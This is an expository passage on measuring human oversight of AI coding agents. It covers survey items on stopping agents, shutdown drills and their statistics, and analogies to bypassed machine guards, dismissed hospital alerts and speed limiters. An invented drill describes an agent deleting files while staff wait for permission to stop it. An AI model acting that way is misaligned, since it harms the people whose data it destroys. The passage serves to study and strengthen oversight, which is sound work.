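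Events at a company can also change how safe people feel speaking up. In October 2026, Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the three dismissed researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said that the researchers had violated policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

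### Willingness, permission, knowledge and blame

In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) concluded from focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry that stopping unsafe work depends on procedures, colleagues and technical conditions as well as individual willingness. A single question about whether someone "would stop the agent" does not separate these factors.

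An accident that Perez describes shows that people who are willing to help may still not stop a machine. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but none pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Perhaps the riders didn't notice the button, didn't think of it or felt that it was not theirs to press. A survey of their willingness to help strangers would not have distinguished between these explanations.

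The insurer could use one item for each possible obstacle. These examples are untested, and they all concern a colleague's agent so that the answers are comparable.

| What it measures | Item | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | "If I had permission, knew how and faced no blame, I would stop a colleague's agent that was damaging files, even if it cost an afternoon's work" | Examples of the damage that an agent can do |
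| Permission | "I am allowed to stop a colleague's agent without asking anyone first" | A clear rule, or a change to the rule |
| Knowledge | "I know how to stop an agent that a colleague started" | Practice |
| Fear of blame | "If I stopped a colleague's agent and nothing was wrong, it would count against me" | Visible support for people who raise false alarms |

The willingness item is long because it has to rule out the other three obstacles. Trial interviews should check whether people accept the item's conditions, since an employee who has seen a colleague punished may be unable to imagine having "faced no blame".

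The security team can check some of the answers. If the developer says she isn't allowed to stop a colleague's agent but the company's rules allow it, she needs to hear about the rule. If she says she knows how to stop one, the team can ask her to stop a harmless test agent. That would not show whether she can recognise a dangerous agent, and the team would need a more realistic test to find out.

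### Shutdown drills

In a shutdown drill, the security team makes an agent misbehave in a copy of the company's systems and records who stops it, if anyone, and when. Staff should know that drills happen but not when. Some drills should contain no fault, because otherwise a developer who stops every agent that looks unusual would get a perfect score. The results shouldn't affect anyone's appraisal, or the drills would create fear of blame.

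Recording each step is much more useful than recording only the final stop. An invented drill might go like this:

| Minutes since the fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts deleting files |
| 4 | The monitor sends an alert |
| 9 | The developer opens the alert |
| 11 | She asks her manager for permission to stop the agent |
| 23 | The manager agrees |
| 24 | She presses the stop button |
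| 26 | The agent's last process ends |

The agent ran for 26 minutes, and the developer spent 12 of them waiting for permission to stop it. Letting her stop it without asking could have nearly halved the delay, while a campaign to make her more willing would have saved very little time. A log of button presses would show the agent as stopped during the last two minutes, when it was still deleting files.

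Drill results should account for the drills in which nobody stops the agent. Suppose people stop it in 7 of 10 drills, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 14 minutes, and nobody does in the other three before the drills end at 30 minutes. The average of the seven times is 6 minutes, which makes the results look better than they are because it leaves out the three failures. The team should report that 30% of the drills failed and that the median over all ten was 7 minutes. The average waiting times in the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues also leave out everyone who left the robot on.

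Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. If the true chance of failure in each drill is p, and the drills are independent, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest failure rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

After 30 shutdown drills without a failure, a company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of drills, gives the same answer. If staff failed to stop the agent 1 time in 20, the company would still have about a 21% chance of seeing no failures in 30 drills. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take 299 drills without a failure, more than most companies could realistically run.

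The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble real faults and that their results are independent. If the same on-call engineer stopped the agent in all 30 drills, the company has learned almost nothing about what would happen with someone else on call. The team should vary who is on duty, whose agent misbehaves and whether a manager is available.

A vignette experiment can cover far more combinations of circumstances than live drills can. Participants read descriptions of situations in which chosen details vary at random, and judge each one. If 200 developers each judged five situations, the team would have 1,000 answers for estimating how the losses from stopping a system, the strength of the evidence and a manager's presence affect what people say they would do. These answers are only stated intentions, and five answers from the same person are not independent. But they could help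 the team choose which situations to test in its few live drills. For instance, if developers said they would hesitate most to stop a senior colleague's agent on release day, the team could test that situation in a drill.

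## How people treat machine guards, hospital alerts and speed limiters

Factories, hospitals and carmakers used safety devices long before anyone needed to oversee an AI agent, so researchers have had decades to find out how people treat them. Machine guards, prescribing alerts and speed limiters all slow people down in what they are trying to do, and people can bypass all three.

In hospital and traffic research, "override" means pushing past a safety device, as when a doctor overrides an alert or a driver overrides a speed limiter. This is nearly the opposite of the developer's override, which holds the agent back. To keep the two meanings apart, this section uses "dismiss" for alerts, "push past" for limiters and "bypass" for guards.

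### How often people bypass machine guards

A typical guard on a milling machine is a door with an interlock, a switch that stops the dangerous parts from running while the door is open. An operator can sometimes bypass it just by unscrewing the small metal tongue from the door and leaving it plugged into the switch, so that the machine runs with the door open.

The best-known figures come from German accident insurers. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, collected 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that people had permanently bypassed 14.1% of machine safeguards and temporarily bypassed another 22.7%, about 37% in total.

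These figures are opinions, since nobody counted the safeguards. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is narrow, about 13.2% to 15.1%, but it shows only how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, which could still be wrong. Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points. Inspectors' estimates add up to 38%, compared with 32% for the companies' own specialists. Apfeld and colleagues considered a full count but rejected it as too expensive, because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies.

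Later documents tend to drop this qualification. *A new app* (2018), from the insurers' research institute IFA, puts the share of bypassed devices at around a third without mentioning that this is an estimate. A safety team could easily do the same with its own survey, for example by shortening "managers think that 20% of developers skip prompts" to "20% of developers skip prompts".

A second German survey ran from 2020 to 2022 and had 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals. They estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. The insurers' national association, DGUV, published the results in *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*.

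The 37% and 27% figures can't be compared directly to show a decline in bypassing, because the first survey asked about safeguards and the second about machines. If every machine had four safeguards and operators bypassed one of them on 27.2% of machines, they would have bypassed only 6.8% of all safeguards. The second survey also covered many industries, and its estimate for wood and metalworking alone was 39.6% of machines. Better evidence of a decline is that 57% of respondents thought bypassing had become less common over the past decade, while 18.5% thought it had increased, though this too is only their impression.

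The insurer would also have to choose whether to count developers who have ever switched on automatic approval, sessions that ran with it, or commands that nobody checked. If 10% of developers use automatic approval and they run half of all the agent's commands, the rate is 10% when counted by developer and at least 50% when counted by command.

### What the operators thought

In the second survey, 81.4% of respondents said that nobody should tolerate bypassing. The respondents were mostly safety professionals, not the people who work at the machines, so this doesn't show that people bypass guards they claim to support. A safety team would create the same false contradiction if it compared its security analysts' survey answers about approval prompts with developers' logs.

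In a second part of their study, Apfeld and colleagues had inspectors fill in a long questionnaire about 202 machines on which they had found a bypassed safeguard or heard about one from staff. Inspectors and safety specialists rated the resulting danger at 4.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while operators rated it at 2.53. More than 80% of the operators did not feel unsafe, and nearly a third regarded the safeguard as harassment.

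Apfeld and colleagues suggest that operators come to see bypassing a guard as harmless because they learn from experience that nothing usually happens. This is plausible, but the study included no operators who had not bypassed their guards. Those operators might have rated the danger just as low, in which case a low rating would not explain who bypasses a guard.

Some of the answers recorded for operators may be the inspectors' own. Inspectors completed only about 31% of the questionnaires on site, and they had instructions to give their own assessment where they couldn't ask the operator. One question was also badly worded, because it combined whether operators gladly accepted the increased risk of an accident with whether they were brave, and allowed only a single yes or no. The 29% who said yes may have been agreeing with either part.

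The answers about the work itself are more useful. About a quarter of operators said the bypass made work faster or more productive, and many bypassed the guard to see what the machine was doing. For roughly 30% to 40% of the machines bypassed for automatic operation or for setting up, there was no safe way to do that work with the safeguard in place. For those tasks, even an operator who took safety seriously would have had to bypass the guard or leave the job undone.

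Bypassing a safeguard took only about 12 minutes on average and usually needed no special tool or key. In 69% of cases where people bypassed a safeguard for a particular task, they left it bypassed when the machine returned to automatic operation. A developer who turns off prompts for one awkward task could likewise forget to turn them back on, so a log should record how long a bypass lasts as well as when it starts.

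### Rating the task instead of the worker

ISO 14119, an international standard for interlocks, includes a method for assessing how much incentive people have to bypass a guard. The current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). The method is older than this edition, and the accident insurers' institute offers it as a free app.

An assessor fills in a table for each safeguard, with a row for every task, such as setting up, changing a workpiece or finding a fault. Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020) reproduces a version from a manufacturer of safety switches. In that version, the assessor first records whether the machine's operating modes permit the task and whether somebody can do it without bypassing the safeguard. The assessor then rates the benefit of bypassing the safeguard as none, minor or substantial under 11 headings, including speed, convenience, precision, a better view and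 fewer interruptions.

Haghighi (2020), in *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool*, explains how the original spreadsheet turns these entries into a result:

- The incentive is "high" if the answer to either question is no, whatever the benefits.
- It is "present" if both answers are yes and the bypass has at least one benefit, even a minor one.
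- It is "low" if both answers are yes and the bypass has no benefits.

None of the entries concerns the worker's attitude, partly because manufacturers can use the method while they are still designing a machine, before there is anyone to survey. They can also act on the result, for example by fitting a larger window or adding a slow mode for setting up, but have little influence over attitudes in a customer's factory. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, warns that machines without suitable modes for setting up are "inevitably operated with defeated safeguards" and treats this as a design fault.

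The method transfers easily to an approval prompt. In this invented example, the insurer rates four tasks that its developers give to the coding agent:

| Task | Permitted with prompts on? | Possible without a bypass? | Benefit of a bypass | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining existing code, which triggers no prompts | Yes | Yes | None | Low |
| Deleting one old table | Yes | Yes | Slightly faster | Present |
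| Renaming a field in 300 files, with a prompt for each | Yes | Yes | Much faster, far fewer interruptions | Present |
| Moving a database overnight, when nobody is there to answer | Yes | No | Work finished by morning | High |

The last row of the table is the most valuable because it shows that developers who move databases can't do the job with prompts on. A survey might record this as a poor attitude to prompts. The insurer could let the agent work overnight on an isolated copy, or have someone on duty to answer the prompts.

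The table also shows a weakness of the method. It gives the same result for deleting one table and for renaming a field in 300 files, although the second task makes a bypass much more tempting. Almost any prompt takes a few seconds, so the method would rate nearly every task with a prompt as "present". The insurer should therefore look at the individual benefits as well as the final result.

A high incentive also doesn't mean that somebody will bypass the safeguard. Haghighi found no evidence in the literature that anyone had tested or validated the method, and notes that it omits the company's culture. She developed a broader tool that adds workers' behaviour and the corporate climate, and rates the probability of bypassing on four levels. Five safety practitioners at four companies applied it to 18 machines, and their feedback showed 82% satisfaction. This suggests that the tool is usable,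 but doesn't show that its predictions are correct.

Some evidence suggests that management matters. In the later German survey, respondents estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 33% of machines in companies where a superior had known about a bypass, compared with 22.9% where no superior had. The comparison is partly circular, because a superior can only know about a bypass if one has happened. Both answers also came from the same respondents. It would still be a mistake to drop attitudes and culture from a survey of oversight altogether.

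The main thing for a safety team to copy from machine safety is the order of work. The team should first find out which tasks the mechanism makes impossible or very slow, then fix those problems, and only then ask staff how they feel about the mechanism. Otherwise it may spend months trying to persuade people who have no workable alternative.

AI agents change quickly, which limits the comparison. A milling machine's moving parts stay much the same for years, so an assessment of its guard remains useful. Within weeks, an update could change which commands an agent runs and how often it asks for approval. The insurer would have to repeat the assessment after each major update, and earlier survey answers might describe a system that no longer exists.

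### Hospital alerts and justified dismissals

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies, dangerous drug combinations and duplicate prescriptions. Doctors can usually dismiss an alert and continue, sometimes after choosing a reason from a list. Hospital studies have commonly found that doctors dismiss more than half of these alerts, although the rate varies widely between hospitals and types of alert.

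A high dismissal rate can reflect fatigue, like the approval fatigue of people who use coding agents, but it can also reflect poor alerts. For example, the software may warn about an allergy when the record only describes an upset stomach years ago and the patient has taken the drug safely since. Researchers therefore ask clinicians to read the patient's record and judge whether each dismissal was appropriate. These clinicians have often judged a large share to be appropriate, though the share varies widely by type of alert.

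Even this share can mislead. Suppose doctors dismiss 900 of 1,000 alerts, and reviewers decide that 60 of those dismissals were wrong. The hospital then switches off 700 useless alerts, all of which doctors had rightly dismissed. These numbers are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 1,000 | 300 |
| Alerts dismissed | 900 | 200 |
| Dismissal rate | 90% | 67% |
| Wrong dismissals | 60 | 60 |
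| Wrong dismissals as a share of all dismissals | 7% | 30% |

Doctors have made exactly the same decisions about the remaining alerts, and the number of wrong dismissals is the only figure in the table that shows this. The dismissal rate makes them look more careful, while the share of wrong dismissals makes them look much more careless. If the change helps, the number of wrong dismissals will fall because doctors have more attention for the 300 alerts that are left.

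Reviewing dismissed alerts has two other gaps. Reviewers count dismissing a useless alert as appropriate even if the doctor didn't read it, so the review can't show whether she would notice a serious one. Reviewers who look only at dismissals also miss cases where a doctor followed a mistaken alert and gave up a good prescription.

The insurer should therefore have experts review random samples of approved and refused commands without telling them what the developer decided. It should report the number of harmful approvals alongside any percentage. If most prompts are about harmless commands, the insurer should first remove some of those prompts, because training people to read 1,000 pointless prompts would mostly waste their time.

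But evidence that doctors are often right to dismiss alerts is no reason to assume that developers are usually right to approve commands. A doctor who dismisses an alert is keeping to her own decision, often with information about the patient that the software lacks, whereas a developer who approves a command is accepting the agent's decision and may not know the reason for it.

### Speed limiters and the drivers who speed

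Some cars have a limiter that keeps them within the local speed limit unless the driver presses a button or pushes the pedal hard. In field trials, researchers have fitted these limiters to cars, logged the speeds and asked the drivers what they thought. Research on AI oversight rarely records both behavior and opinions.

Speed limiter trials can test whether the people who most need a safety device accept it least. In British trials, drivers who were more inclined to speed tended to override the limiter more. Such drivers also seem to like the device less, although the evidence on attitudes is less clear and some keen speeders welcome the help.

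Part of the pattern comes from how the device works because, as with the stop button, drivers can override the limiter only when they have occasion to, and a driver who never speeds has none. It is fairer to count overrides as a share of the times the limiter holds drivers back. Drivers in trials have also usually agreed to take part, which probably leaves out some of the people who dislike the idea most.

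The German surveys of machine guards can't settle the question for factories. DGUV reports that everyone who considered bypassing acceptable, at least in exceptional cases, came from a company with fewer than 50 employees. The estimated share of machines with bypassed safeguards was also higher in these companies (37.1%, compared with 23.1% in large companies). These findings would fit the pattern very well, but DGUV gives the respondents who accepted bypassing as 18.6% of the sample, while only 14% of the sample worked in or for companies that small. The two percentages can't both be right if they refer to all respondents.

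If the pattern does hold, an average acceptance score will make a device look better than it is. Suppose that 80 of 100 drivers each speed for one hour a month and rate the limiter 6 out of 7, while the other 20 each speed for 16 hours and rate it 2. The average rating is a respectable 5.2:

(80 × 6 + 20 × 2) / 100 = 5.2

But the 20 drivers account for 320 of the 400 hours of speeding. Weighting each rating by the driver's hours of speeding gives a much worse result:

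(80 × 6 + 320 × 2) / 400 = 2.8

If the limiter ended all of the first group's speeding and a quarter of the second group's, it would remove 160 hours of speeding, 80 from each group, or 40% of the total. Researchers could truthfully report that 80% of drivers obeyed the limiter completely, although most of the speeding would continue.

The insurer could likewise weight its survey by the number of risky commands each developer's agent runs. Weighting may make a difference, since Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems more often reported approving actions without close review. The team should record those commands for a few weeks before it introduces a new prompt. Once the prompt is in place, developers may change how they use the agent or move their riskiest work elsewhere, and a log started then would make them look as if they had never needed the prompt.

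Weighting by need is harder for AI than for cars because need is harder to measure. A car's computer can compare its speed with the legal limit every second, without human judgment. Coding agents have no comparable limit, so a developer whose agent does unusual but careful work could be wrongly classified as having a high need for oversight.
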